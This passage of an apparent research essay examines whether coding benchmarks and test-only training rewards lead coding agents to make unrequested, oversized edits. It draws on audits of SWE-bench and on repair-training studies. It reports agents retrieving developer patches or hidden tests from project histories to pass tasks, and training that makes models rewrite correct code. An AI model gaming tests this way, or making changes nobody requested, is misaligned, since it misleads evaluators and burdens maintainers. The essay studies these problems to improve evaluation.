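One experiment suggests that Δ can be negative. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. They then repeated the request, adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 pairs of runs, the instruction cut the excess size of passing repairs by about a third and raised the average pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7%.

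The clause may have helped in other ways, such as by making the models read the existing code more carefully. Extra edits also had little chance to help in these tasks. Each function was correct before the researchers added the bugs, so undoing them was always enough to pass, and a larger rewrite could help only a model that had failed to find the bugs. The result is therefore better evidence that *b* is above zero than that *g* is small on real benchmarks, where the tests sometimes check behaviour the request doesn't mention.

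### Tests that check more than the request

A wide test is a task test that requires behaviour the task description does not mention. Wide tests are the clearest source of *g*, because an agent that makes only the requested change will fail them.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found wide tests in 18.8% of these tasks, which is about 26 tasks, or 5% of the benchmark's 500. Another 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation. For example, one test file imports a helper function by a name that the description never mentions. Extra edits seldom help with such tests, because the agent would have to guess the name.

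OpenAI's example of a wide test comes from sympy-18199, a task based on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the task description, it misses the root 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. But the developer's pull request also fixed two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI reports that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

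An agent could pass this task by adding features that the description never requested, but only if it added the right ones. Another input check or a renamed variable would not help. Zhu and colleagues had a language model classify 530 passing repairs that were much larger than necessary. About 64% added defensive checks or fallbacks and 63% reworked how the function computed its result, while only 24% added features such as extra plots. If agents behave similarly in full repositories, most of their extra edits would not help them pass a wide test.

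A rough calculation suggests how much wide tests could matter. If an agent resolves 400 of the 500 tasks and fails all 26 with wide tests, those 26 make up about a quarter of its failures. For *g* to reach 0.10, the agent's extra edits would have to supply the missing behaviour in about 38% of those 26 tasks. If they did so in only 5%, *g* would be 0.013, and extra edits would raise the score only if *b* were below about 0.003. The benchmark may contain more than 26 tasks with wide tests, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

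OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too. The audit probably dates from May 2026 or later, because it describes eight months of rising scores on the benchmark, which appeared in September 2025. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

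In this second audit, OpenAI renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts", meaning that the hidden tests enforce a requirement that an agent could not reasonably infer from the description. The new term implies that the fault is in the description rather than the test, which suggests adding the requirement to the description. Until someone does, the agent has the same incentive to make extra changes.

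The audit also counted low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigator agents chose it in 4.1%. Low-coverage tests give an agent little reason to add anything, because doing part of the requested work is already enough to pass. But they also make an extra edit less likely to cause a failure, so they reduce both *g* and *b*.

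Others found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, audited the whole benchmark and judged 15 to 24% of its tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that demand particular names. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, some for reasons other than wide tests.

### Ambiguous requests

A request can have several reasonable readings while the tests check only one. OpenAI says this was true of many tasks in the original SWE-bench. A developer who was unsure could ask the person who reported the issue, but an agent on these benchmarks has to choose a reading or try to satisfy several at once.

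Suppose a request reads "let users export the report as a spreadsheet", and the hidden tests are equally likely to check for an Excel file or a plain-text table. An agent that supports only one format passes half the time, while one that supports both always passes, as long as the second format doesn't break anything. The maintainer wanted only one format and now has to maintain both, but the benchmark gives the more elaborate patch a higher score on average. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the second format is unrequested, since the wording allows either.

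An agent can cover several readings of a task only when they are compatible. If the function could be meant to return either an empty string or a zero for a missing price, the agent has to choose one. A wrong guess can also make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have passed, as happened with the idempotency keys.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that ambiguity triggers many oversized repairs. A single-character bug can look like a sign that the code lacks proper checks, and the model then adds them. In their experiment, these additions did not help the code pass the tests, so a model can respond to ambiguity by making extra changes even when they bring no advantage.

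### Remembering the developer patch

Models may also pass wide tests because they have memorized the developer patch. If so, a high score on such tasks is weak evidence of whether making unrequested changes generally raises scores.

OpenAI found a clear example in the task django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 on this task included the idea that Django might have added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

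If a model adds `edit_only` from memory and passes the tests, the grading rewards an unrequested change. But an agent that habitually invents options would be very unlikely to pass, because it would have to come up with the same parameter and name. Memory can make *g* large for a few specific edits while leaving it near zero for all the others.

*BenchChecker* (2026) suggests that memory matters most on hard tasks. The researchers removed tasks that models had probably seen in training and recalculated the scores of the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified. The systems' overall resolve rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, every system's rate fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests memory more directly. It gives a model only a task's identifier and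 a few facts from the issue, and experts check whether the model can name the affected files, explain the fix or reproduce the patch.

Agents can also look up the solution. In *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent with access to the internet and the project's full history obtained the solution or the hidden tests in 19 of 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks. Its resolve rate was 65%, compared with 50% when the researchers blocked both routes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An agent that finds the developer patch can copy features the task doesn't mention along with the fix.

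Memorizing the developers' patches word for word cannot explain every pass. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which describes a benchmark that includes refactoring tasks, found that agents' passing patches did not look like copies of the developers' patches. But that comparison would not detect a case like `edit_only`, because a model can remember that a parameter exists and write its own code for it.

Newly written tasks can help separate the two explanations. Memory should help only if the solution was public before the model's training ended, and it should lead the model to add what the developer added. A general habit should produce more varied additions and should appear on new tasks as well as old ones.

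### How scores influence the models people use

Benchmark scores influence models partly through the decisions of people who read them. OpenAI acknowledges in its second audit that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities. But companies also hear from users who complain about sprawling patches, and a benchmark loses influence once people stop trusting it, as happened when OpenAI lost trust in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Published rankings therefore probably have only a weak influence on how agents edit.

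The connection is much closer in training. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that requires every test to pass as a standard recipe for training software engineering agents. The benchmarks use the same rule for scoring. Liu and colleagues trained their models in a similar way and also used SWE-bench Verified to choose which saved version of each model to report. The choice mattered because the smaller model's score peaked after 250 training steps and then fell by 8.6 percentage points over the next 200.

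Training can even spread a habit that does nothing to raise the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection, also describes reinforcement learning. Let *s* be 1 if an attempt contains an unrequested change and 0 if it doesn't, and let *ω* be the factor by which a training step multiplies that attempt's probability. Then

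change in the share of attempts with unrequested changes = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and includes extra edits in four of them. Three of those four pass, as do two of the other four. If training kept only the passing attempts, *ω* would be 8/5 for each pass and 0 for each failure, and the share of attempts with extra edits would rise from 4/8 to 3/5. A real training step changes the probabilities much less, but in the same direction.

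If attempts with extra edits pass more often, training makes those edits more common, even if they didn't cause the passes. For example, the model may sometimes read the code more thoroughly, and those attempts may both fix the bug and add needless checks. Removing the checks would not change the pass rate, so Δ is zero, but training still makes them more common. Conversely, if confused attempts tend to produce sprawling patches and fail, training makes such patches rarer.

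Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the reward ignored a trait that some answers had. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the hints were right, the model learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones. When a quarter or fewer were right, wrong hints had almost no influence on its answers. In the same way, an agent could learn to add features if doing so often satisfied hidden tests, and then keep adding them where nobody wants them. However, wide tests are much rarer than helpful hints were in this experiment.

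The choice of training tasks may strengthen the effect. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task, so a task has no influence if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Liu and colleagues also stopped using a task once all eight attempts at it had passed, and by step 350 they had dropped 44% of the smaller model's 7,500 tasks. The remaining tasks have lower values of *p*, where extra edits can help most. If many of them had wide tests, training would increasingly focus on cases where unrequested changes could be rewarded.

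Liu and colleagues took steps to prevent this. They began with 17,861 tasks from three public training collections, all with working fail-to-pass tests. They had a language model compare the issue, tests and developer patch for each task and look for mismatches. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. In another 1,233 (7%), the tests required behaviour the issue didn't mention, and the model rewrote the issue to include it. The 7% is probably an underestimate, because the model checked for unmentioned requirements only in tasks that had no other serious fault. Of the 7,500 tasks the researchers kept, 16% had needed such a rewrite.

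### Does training on test results enlarge patches?

The best evidence that it can comes from single functions. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained two small models to repair faulty code in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. They recorded how often a repair passed, and how often it passed while changing no more lines than the reference fix:

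| Model and language | Passing repairs, before → after training | Passing repairs no larger than the reference, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% |

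In every case the models passed more often after training, but a smaller share of their passing repairs were at least as compact as the reference fix. That share fell most for the bigger model on Verilog, from 64% to 12%.

Training on correctness clearly made these repairs larger, but the models didn't need larger edits to pass. When Ke and colleagues trained the same models on the same data with a penalty for large edits, the bigger model passed 68.7% of the Verilog tasks, slightly more than without the penalty. Rewriting a whole function may have been the first successful method the models found, and the reward didn't favor smaller fixes. That would be enough for large rewrites to become common, even though they had no advantage over a careful small fix.

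It is unclear whether the same happens with coding agents. These models returned a complete function each time, so rewriting it took little more effort than repairing it. An agent in a repository usually edits files in place and can't rewrite the whole project. The agent also risks breaking pass-to-pass tests for code unrelated to the bug, so *b* may be higher.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference with another small model. After training that rewarded only correctness, its passing repairs had an average excess size of 0.189, on a scale where 0 means that the repair changes as much code as the minimal fix. When training also penalized larger edits, the average was 0.050, and the model passed more often (78.2% compared with 73.5%). This shows that rewarding only correctness leaves repairs larger than necessary. Whether the training enlarged them is unclear, because the closest figure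 for the untrained model, 0.089, comes from a different test.

In the most relevant experiment with full repositories, Liu and colleagues took 4,889 tasks whose tests had accepted wrong patches. They trained two copies of a model on these tasks, one with the original tests and one with stronger tests. After 200 steps, the copy trained with stronger tests resolved 59.1% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, while the other had reached no more than 55.5% after 350. By step 250, the copy trained with stronger tests had also mastered fewer of its training tasks (29.0% compared with 40.9%), probably because wrong patches no longer counted as successes.

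This is good evidence that flaws in training tests affect what an agent learns. But the experiment compared resolve rates, not the number of unrequested changes, and the strengthened tests were meant to reject wrong patches rather than unnecessary additions.

None of these studies isolates the effect behind the strong claim, that test-based rewards make coding agents add more unrequested changes because those changes help them pass. Researchers could look for it by training one copy of an agent on the 1,233 tasks with their original issues and another on the same tasks with the rewritten issues, keeping the tests the same. Only the first copy would gain from adding behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. If it then made more unrequested changes than the second on separate tasks with complete descriptions, wide tests would be the likely cause.

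## Whether agents with higher scores make more unneeded edits

If benchmarks reward extra changes, agents with high resolve rates should make more of them than agents with low rates. This pattern would not prove that benchmarks reward extra changes, because better agents differ from worse ones in many other ways, but its absence would be evidence against a large effect. Patch size is the simplest measure to compare, but it counts wanted and unwanted changes together.

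### Patch size

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches for the same tasks, counting added and deleted lines. Each of the 28 systems wrote larger patches on average than the developers did, and the median system changed about 2.2 times as many lines.

Higher-scoring systems also wrote larger patches. Excluding four systems with extreme averages, patches from the 12 systems with the highest resolve rates were on average 223% larger than the developers' patches, compared with 118% for the 12 with the lowest. But the two groups overlap a lot. A random patch from the higher-scoring group would be larger, relative to the developer's, than a random patch from the lower-scoring group only about 58% of the time.

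The scaffolds may explain part of this difference. Systems that revise a patch repeatedly produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% for the other systems, and repeated revision could raise both a patch's size and its chance of passing. The study includes one scaffold, SWE-agent, with five models. Patches from its two highest-scoring models were 691% and 276% larger than the developers', and those from the other three were 4,462%, 1,009% and 466% larger, so larger patches did not go with higher scores within that scaffold. Explicit instructions to keep changes minimal made little visible difference. Patches were 209% larger than the developers' in systems with such instructions and 191% larger in systems without them.

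The line counts also include tests and leftover scripts. One system's patches averaged more than 150 times the size of the developers' patches, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained such files.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed most of these complications in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* by comparing models run in the same scaffold and ignoring new files, test changes and anything not written in Python. The models still wrote more code than the developers on average, but the excess was largely unrelated to resolve rate. It was larger for more recently released models. Something that changed over time, such as how companies train models to write code, may have lengthened patches without raising scores.

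Wang, Yang and colleagues also had two language models explain why some successful patches were longer than the developers'. The models found scope creep in 50 to 65% of these patches. That is probably too high, because the researchers told the models to assume that the developer's patch was optimal and to count as scope creep any edit to a function the developer hadn't changed.

Average ratios can be misleading too. Suppose a developer fixes one bug in 2 lines and another in 40, and an agent uses 10 and 32. Both write 42 lines in total, but the agent's patches are 5 and 0.8 times as long as the developer's, so the average ratio is 2.9.

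The developers' reference patches are a different baseline for patch size on each benchmark. Shayanfar and colleagues examined the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved across their five benchmarks. Its patches were larger than the reference patches on FeatBench, smaller on FeatureBench, and about the same size on the other three. FeatBench gives the agent no hints about the implementation, which may leave more room for extra work. FeatureBench creates tasks by deleting code from a working program. About a third of the lines in its reference patches are comments and documentation, which an agent may not need to restore to pass the tests.

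Within the Claude family, stronger models' successful patches were more likely to touch about as many files as the reference patch. The share was 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54% for Opus 4.6. If editing extra files led to higher scores, we would expect the opposite pattern, though the comparison is imperfect because each model resolved a different set of tasks.

### Reverting one edit at a time

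Goel and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether each edit was needed instead of measuring how much an agent wrote. They analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE. All the models ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent.

They first replayed the file changes in each run, to recreate the final patch and find out which step had written each part. They then divided the patch into edits. An edit is a block of neighbouring changed lines, and a new file counts as one edit. For each edit, they restored the original lines, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task tests. If a test failed, the edit was needed. The patch's score is

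necessity precision = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / N,

where N is the number of edits, and nᵢ is 1 if edit i is needed and 0 if it isn't. For the `parse_date` patch, in which only the fix is needed, this gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4.

SWE-bench's grader resets the test files, so a measure of unneeded edits that counted test edits would mostly reflect how many tests an agent writes. Goel and colleagues therefore based their main results on code edits, excluding tests, documentation, configuration files and comments.

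A patch with a single code edit always scores 1 on this measure, however long the edit is. Such patches make up 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's successful patches and 39% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The score also depends on how much the tests check. The developers' patches average 0.864 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.785 on DeepSWE, but only about 0.5 on SWE-bench Pro, where passing the tests requires roughly half of the developers' code edits. A low score can therefore result from weak tests as well as from a patch that changes too much, and scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

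### What the extra edits are

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model in this study changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to what Luo and colleagues found. Most of the extra lines were tests. Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. For code alone, the ratio was 0.86, so the typical model wrote less code than the developers did.

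Goel and colleagues also sorted the extra edits by type, counting test edits and unneeded edits of any other kind as extra. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code, 26% tests, and 12% documentation. DeepSWE's tasks involve adding new features, and their patches contain about six times as many edits, so there is more code that could be unneeded.

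Many projects would welcome the extra tests. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

Agents evidently write most of their unneeded code as part of the solution. Little of it is left over from debugging, as the logging line in `parse_date` was. Of 3,987 unneeded code edits on SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 154 while exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. They wrote 83% while building the fix and 11% while revising it. A language model labelled most of these steps, and nobody checked its labels by hand, but a second model's labels matched on 89% of decisions about whether a step was debugging.

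Repeated revision wasn't the main source of unneeded edits either. About 29% of the code edits that agents made while revising a fix were unneeded, compared with 25% of those in the first version. The larger patches that Luo and colleagues found in systems that revise repeatedly may therefore contain more needed code as well as more unneeded code.

### Agents compared with developers

Agents made slightly fewer unneeded code edits than developers, as judged by the task tests. On SWE-bench Verified, their average necessity precision was 0.887, versus 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models scored higher than the developers on the same tasks, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash scored lower. On DeepSWE, agents averaged 0.797 and developers 0.785. No model scored clearly higher than the developers there, and two scored clearly lower.

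The result for SWE-bench Verified changes with the definition of a needed edit. Goel and colleagues used the results of their extra inputs to build two broader definitions:

| An edit is needed if reverting it… | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| makes a task test fail, or removes behaviour that the developer patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
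| makes a task test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The middle definition uses a stronger oracle, because it credits correct behaviour that the task tests don't check. But it favours the developers, because any developer edit that changes the program's behaviour automatically agrees with the developer patch and counts as needed, while an agent's edit counts only if it produces the same behaviour as that patch. This definition reclassified as needed 84% of the developers' unneeded edits that the researchers examined, compared with 35% of the agents'.

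Most of the edits it still counted as unneeded are the 1,586 (44.6% of those examined) that added behaviour the developer patch lacks. The last definition treats agents and developers alike, but only because it accepts every new behaviour, including features nobody wanted. None of the three definitions depends on whether the issue called for an edit, so they can't show whether agents make more unrequested changes than developers do.

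### Attempts to remove unneeded edits

If extra edits did nothing for the score, an agent should be able to remove them without losing any passes. Goel and colleagues tried several ways to remove them on SWE-bench Verified without using the fail-to-pass tests. In one, they kept the patch as it was when the agent's own tests first passed. In another, they showed each model a finished patch, usually its own, and asked it to justify every edit and drop any it couldn't. They also automatically reverted edits whenever the agent's own tests still passed without them, then repeated this using the pass-to-pass tests as well.

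| Method | Removed edits that were unneeded | Unneeded edits that it removed | Necessity precision, before → after | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's own tests first pass | Not reported | Not reported | 0.700 → 0.710 | 97.3% |
| Ask the model to justify each edit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 0.924 → 0.944 | 98.2% |
| Revert edits while the agent's tests pass | 39.6% | 66.5% | 0.936 → 0.974 | 86.6% |
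| Revert edits while those and the pass-to-pass tests pass | 46.3% | 67.3% | 0.936 → 0.975 | 89.1% |

These figures use the stronger oracle to decide which edits were unneeded. Each method applied to a different set of patches, so small differences between rows mean little. Stopping early barely reduced unneeded code, because most of it was already there when the agent's tests first passed.

The models could identify some of their own unrequested changes. Among edits that weren't needed to pass the task's tests, they dropped 40.5% of those whose behaviour was missing from the developer's patch, compared with 14.7% of those whose behaviour was also in the patch. Automatic reverting removed more edits, but it often deleted code for behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests checked.

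These trials suggest a reason for agents to keep edits they are unsure about. An agent doesn't know which behaviour the hidden tests will check. If it deletes a needed edit, it may fail the whole task, and deleting an unneeded one doesn't raise its score. Automatically reverting edits made more than one in ten patches fail. However, the trials included only patches that had already passed, so removing edits could not improve the score.

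Luo and colleagues also trained a fairly small model to rewrite finished patches more concisely, and applied it to patches from four systems. The original patches were on average 242% longer than the developers', and rewriting reduced this to 4%. After rewriting, 121 patches that had failed now passed, but 93 that had passed now failed, for a net gain of 28 across 2,000 attempts.

The rewriting model could also repair a faulty fix, so the extra edits may not have caused the 121 failures. The rewriter's skill clearly mattered, since each of the four systems lost between 29 and 44 passes when Luo and colleagues simply prompted Claude 4.5 Sonnet to do the same job. Still, patches can evidently shrink by this much with hardly any change in resolve rate, so most of their extra length was not helping them pass.

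### The correlation with resolve rate

Goel and colleagues ranked the models by resolve rate and by necessity precision, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A negative value means that higher-scoring models tended to leave more unneeded code.

| Benchmark | Models | Range of resolve rates | Correlation | p-value |
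|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 | 64.0–89.4% | −0.10 | 0.69 |
| DeepSWE | 17 | 21.2–68.1% | −0.59 | 0.01 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's resolve rate had almost no correlation with how many unneeded edits it left. Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code edits per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved 81.4% and left 1.23. The correlation stayed close to zero when the researchers excluded patches with a single code edit, gave longer edits more weight, or adjusted for which tasks each model had resolved.

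On DeepSWE, the models that resolved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. GPT-5.6 Terra resolved 37.2% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.840, while GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 68.1% with 0.767. The correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared each model with the average of all models on the same task, so the pattern isn't only due to stronger models resolving harder tasks, which need longer patches. The pattern also appears among models from the same company. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is −0.60 among the six Claude models and −0.86 among the seven GPT models.

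Both correlations are based on small numbers of models. If we treat the models as a random sample, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between about −0.54 and +0.39 on SWE-bench Verified, and between −0.83 and −0.15 on DeepSWE. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the models come from only four providers and related models are likely to behave similarly. The ranges also overlap, so the true correlations on the two benchmarks may differ less than the reported ones.

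The DeepSWE result also has at least two explanations that don't involve a reward for extra edits. First, stronger models may handle more of the task's requirements than its tests check. The DeepSWE figures use only those tests, so an edit counts as unneeded even if the stronger oracle would have found it necessary.

Second, the study includes only successful runs. Suppose two agents each make extra edits in half of their patches, and all the patches would pass without those edits. Suppose also that the extra edits break a third of the weaker agent's patches that contain them, but none of the stronger agent's. With the broken patches excluded, extra edits appear in 40% of the weaker agent's patches and 50% of the stronger agent's. The stronger agent appears to make extra edits more often, although the two agents make them equally often and differ only in how often those edits break a patch.

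The choice of harness is a smaller concern. Goel and colleagues ran a few of the models on the same tasks in other coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and average necessity precision changed by no more than 0.016. They didn't check whether the correlations hold across all the models in those agents.

It's also unclear whether developers would object to the edits that necessity precision flags. The researchers prepared 80 edits for people to label but haven't collected any labels yet. As a substitute, they checked whether each edit was outside every function that the developer had changed. This was true of 43% of the flagged edits, compared with 18% of all code edits. Edit size identified such edits no better than chance. Necessity precision is thus more informative than patch size, but more than half of the edits it flags are in functions that the developer changed.

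### Comparing attempts at the same task

Comparisons between models leave many differences uncontrolled, so it helps to look at one model at a time. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that its software repair agent resolved 81.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when its patches were one to four lines long, but 41.7% when they were more than 100 lines long. But hard tasks tend to need large patches, and agents tend to fail them. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the runs, patch size was no longer significantly associated with success.

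Comparing repeated attempts at the same task avoids this problem. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 attempts per task from each of two small models, using programs with a single faulty line. Attempts with smaller edits passed slightly more often, with average correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. Extra edits had little chance to help, since changing one line was always enough, but the results are still evidence that larger edits don't raise the pass rate in general.

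Zhan and colleagues then trained three models with a reward that depended only on passing the tests. They measured edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed, on new tasks. They also asked each model to debug 1,512 programs that were already correct:

| Model size, in parameters | Pass rate, before → after | Edited lines, before → after | Edit precision, before → after | Correct programs left unchanged, before → after |
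|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 36.5% → 55.1% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 35.8% → 30.0% | 30.6% → 19.3% |
| 9 billion | 41.2% → 63.9% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 43.9% → 41.7% | 36.6% → 30.7% |
| 27 billion | 72.9% → 76.3% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 49.8% → 43.2% | 31.1% → 26.9% |

Within each model, training raised the score and lowered the precision of its edits, which matches the correlation on DeepSWE. On new tasks, only the largest model's edits grew, and by just half a line, although Zhan and colleagues say that the reward taught the models to edit more. Training more consistently reduced the useful share of each edit and made the models more willing to change correct code. Zhan and colleagues also call this kind of reward the root cause of over-editing, but at least half of the lines these models edited before training were unnecessary.

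High scores didn't depend on unnecessary edits. When Zhan and colleagues added a reward for editing only the faulty code, the largest model passed 79.3% of the tasks and changed an average of 2.6 lines. When rewarded only for passing tests, it passed slightly fewer tasks and changed about three times as many lines.

### Why necessity precision misses rewarded changes

Necessity precision can't detect the kind of unrequested change that the strong claim is about. If an agent adds unmentioned behaviour that a wide test checks for, reverting the addition makes the test fail, so the measure counts the edit as needed. In the SymPy task, a patch with the requested fix and the two unmentioned ones could have a perfect necessity precision of 1.

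The measure has the opposite limitation for unneeded edits, which by definition did not help their patch pass. The one exception is when either of two edits would be enough, such as two checks that each prevent the same crash. Reverting one changes nothing, but reverting both brings the crash back. This seems rare. When Goel and colleagues simultaneously removed every edit that their stronger oracle classified as unneeded, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed.

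An agent's habit of making extra edits could still raise its score on other tasks. Suppose an agent adds one unrequested feature to each of 100 patches. Three of the features happen to satisfy wide tests, so the agent gains three passes, and the other 97 are useless. The measure records three needed edits and 97 unneeded ones, but it doesn't connect the passes with the useless additions. Across many agents, this habit could produce a negative correlation like the one on DeepSWE, but so could thoroughness or the exclusion of failed runs. The near-zero correlation on SWE-bench Verified suggests that the habit has no large benefit there, although 18 models are too few to rule out a modest one.

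An experiment could separate these possibilities by comparing each edit with the request before running any tests. Researchers would collect every patch that one agent submitted for a benchmark, including the failures. Reviewers who could see the issue and the repository, but not the tests or the developer patch, would mark each code edit as requested or unrequested. The researchers would then remove all the unrequested edits from each patch together and grade both versions:

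| Full patch | Patch without unrequested edits | What the unrequested edits did |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Earned the pass |
| Fails | Passes | Caused the failure |
| Same result | Same result | Did not affect the score |

To estimate Δ, the researchers would subtract the number of failures that unrequested edits caused from the number of passes they caused, then divide by the number of patches. If unrequested edits caused nine passes and four failures among 500 patches, Δ would be 5/500, or one percentage point. Before removing an unrequested helper function, the researchers would have to rewrite any requested code that relies on it. Otherwise, removing the helper could break the program, and they would wrongly conclude that the helper had caused the original pass.

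Labelling the edits would be manageable. Successful patches in the Microsoft study contained about 2.3 code edits each, so 500 patches would contain roughly 1,100. If three reviewers each spent two minutes on every edit, they would need about 110 hours in total. Failed patches may be larger, and disputed edits would take longer.

Repeating this with several agents would test whether a habit of making unrequested edits raises scores. If it does, agents that make more unneeded edits should also pass more tasks because of unrequested edits, mainly where the tests check more than the description asks for. That advantage should disappear when researchers add the missing requirements to the descriptions and run the agents again. Removing edits from finished patches doesn't measure how the extra work affected the run, for example by taking up turns that the agent could have used for the fix. To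 measure that, researchers would also need to run each agent with instructions to make only the requested changes, and repeat each task enough times to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation between runs.

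## Patch measures and scoring rules that would penalize extra edits

That experiment would take too much reviewing for a benchmark that people rerun with every new model. Other measures need less reviewing, but most of them compare a patch with something other than the request, such as the developer patch, a list of files or the task tests. Each of those measures therefore misses some unrequested changes and penalizes some edits that the task required.

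| Measure | Catches | Misses | Wrongly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines, relative to the developer patch | Sprawling patches | Short changes that nobody requested | Added tests, and sound fixes longer than the developer's |
| Distance from a known minimal fix | Rewriting of code that already worked | Extra features in tasks that have no single minimal fix | Different fixes that are equally good |
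| Precision over expected files | Edits in files the task doesn't involve | Extra edits inside an expected file | A fix in a different but suitable file |
| Necessity precision | Separate edits that no task test needs | Additions that a wide test checks | Needed edits that the tests don't check |
| Reviewer's rubric | Extras that the reviewer foresaw | Extras that the reviewer didn't foresee | Sound choices that the reviewer dislikes |

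### Counting changed lines

Counting lines requires no test runs or reviewers, but the counts may not match what people object to. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared two passing patches for each of 50 bugs from Defects4J. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science chose the more reasonable patch in each pair. They were told to prefer the patch that kept the original intent and avoided unnecessary changes.

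The annotators' choices agreed only modestly with a count of changed lines, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.36 and 0.51. Agreement was higher, at 0.65 to 0.87, for edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the old code into the new. In a second round, the researchers used only pairs on which a measure conflicted with a simple size count. Kappa for changed lines fell to between −0.14 and 0.13, which is about chance, while kappa for edit distance was still 0.68 to 0.84. Dividing by the size of the developer patch wouldn't help, because it doesn't change which of two patches for the same bug is larger.

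Line counts are poor measures partly because they treat every changed line alike. Changing `>` to `>=` in a long condition and rewriting the whole condition both count as one deleted line and one added line. Edit distance can distinguish these two edits, but it still measures only how much text changed. The agent that changed the default number of decimals in `format_price` from two to zero replaced a single character, and prices throughout the shop stopped showing cents.

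### Planting a bug with a known fix

If researchers damage a correct program themselves, they know exactly how small a repair can be. Zhu and colleagues did this with their 400 Python functions, which average about ten lines. Half of the planted bugs can be undone by changing one token (a name, number, operator or other unit of code), and none requires changing more than two lines. The researchers measure

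excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where *C* is the damaged function, *G* the original and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* is the number of tokens that differ, divided by the length of the longer function. If a function has 100 tokens, the bug affects one of them and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. That is close to the average of 0.195 for the leading models they tested.

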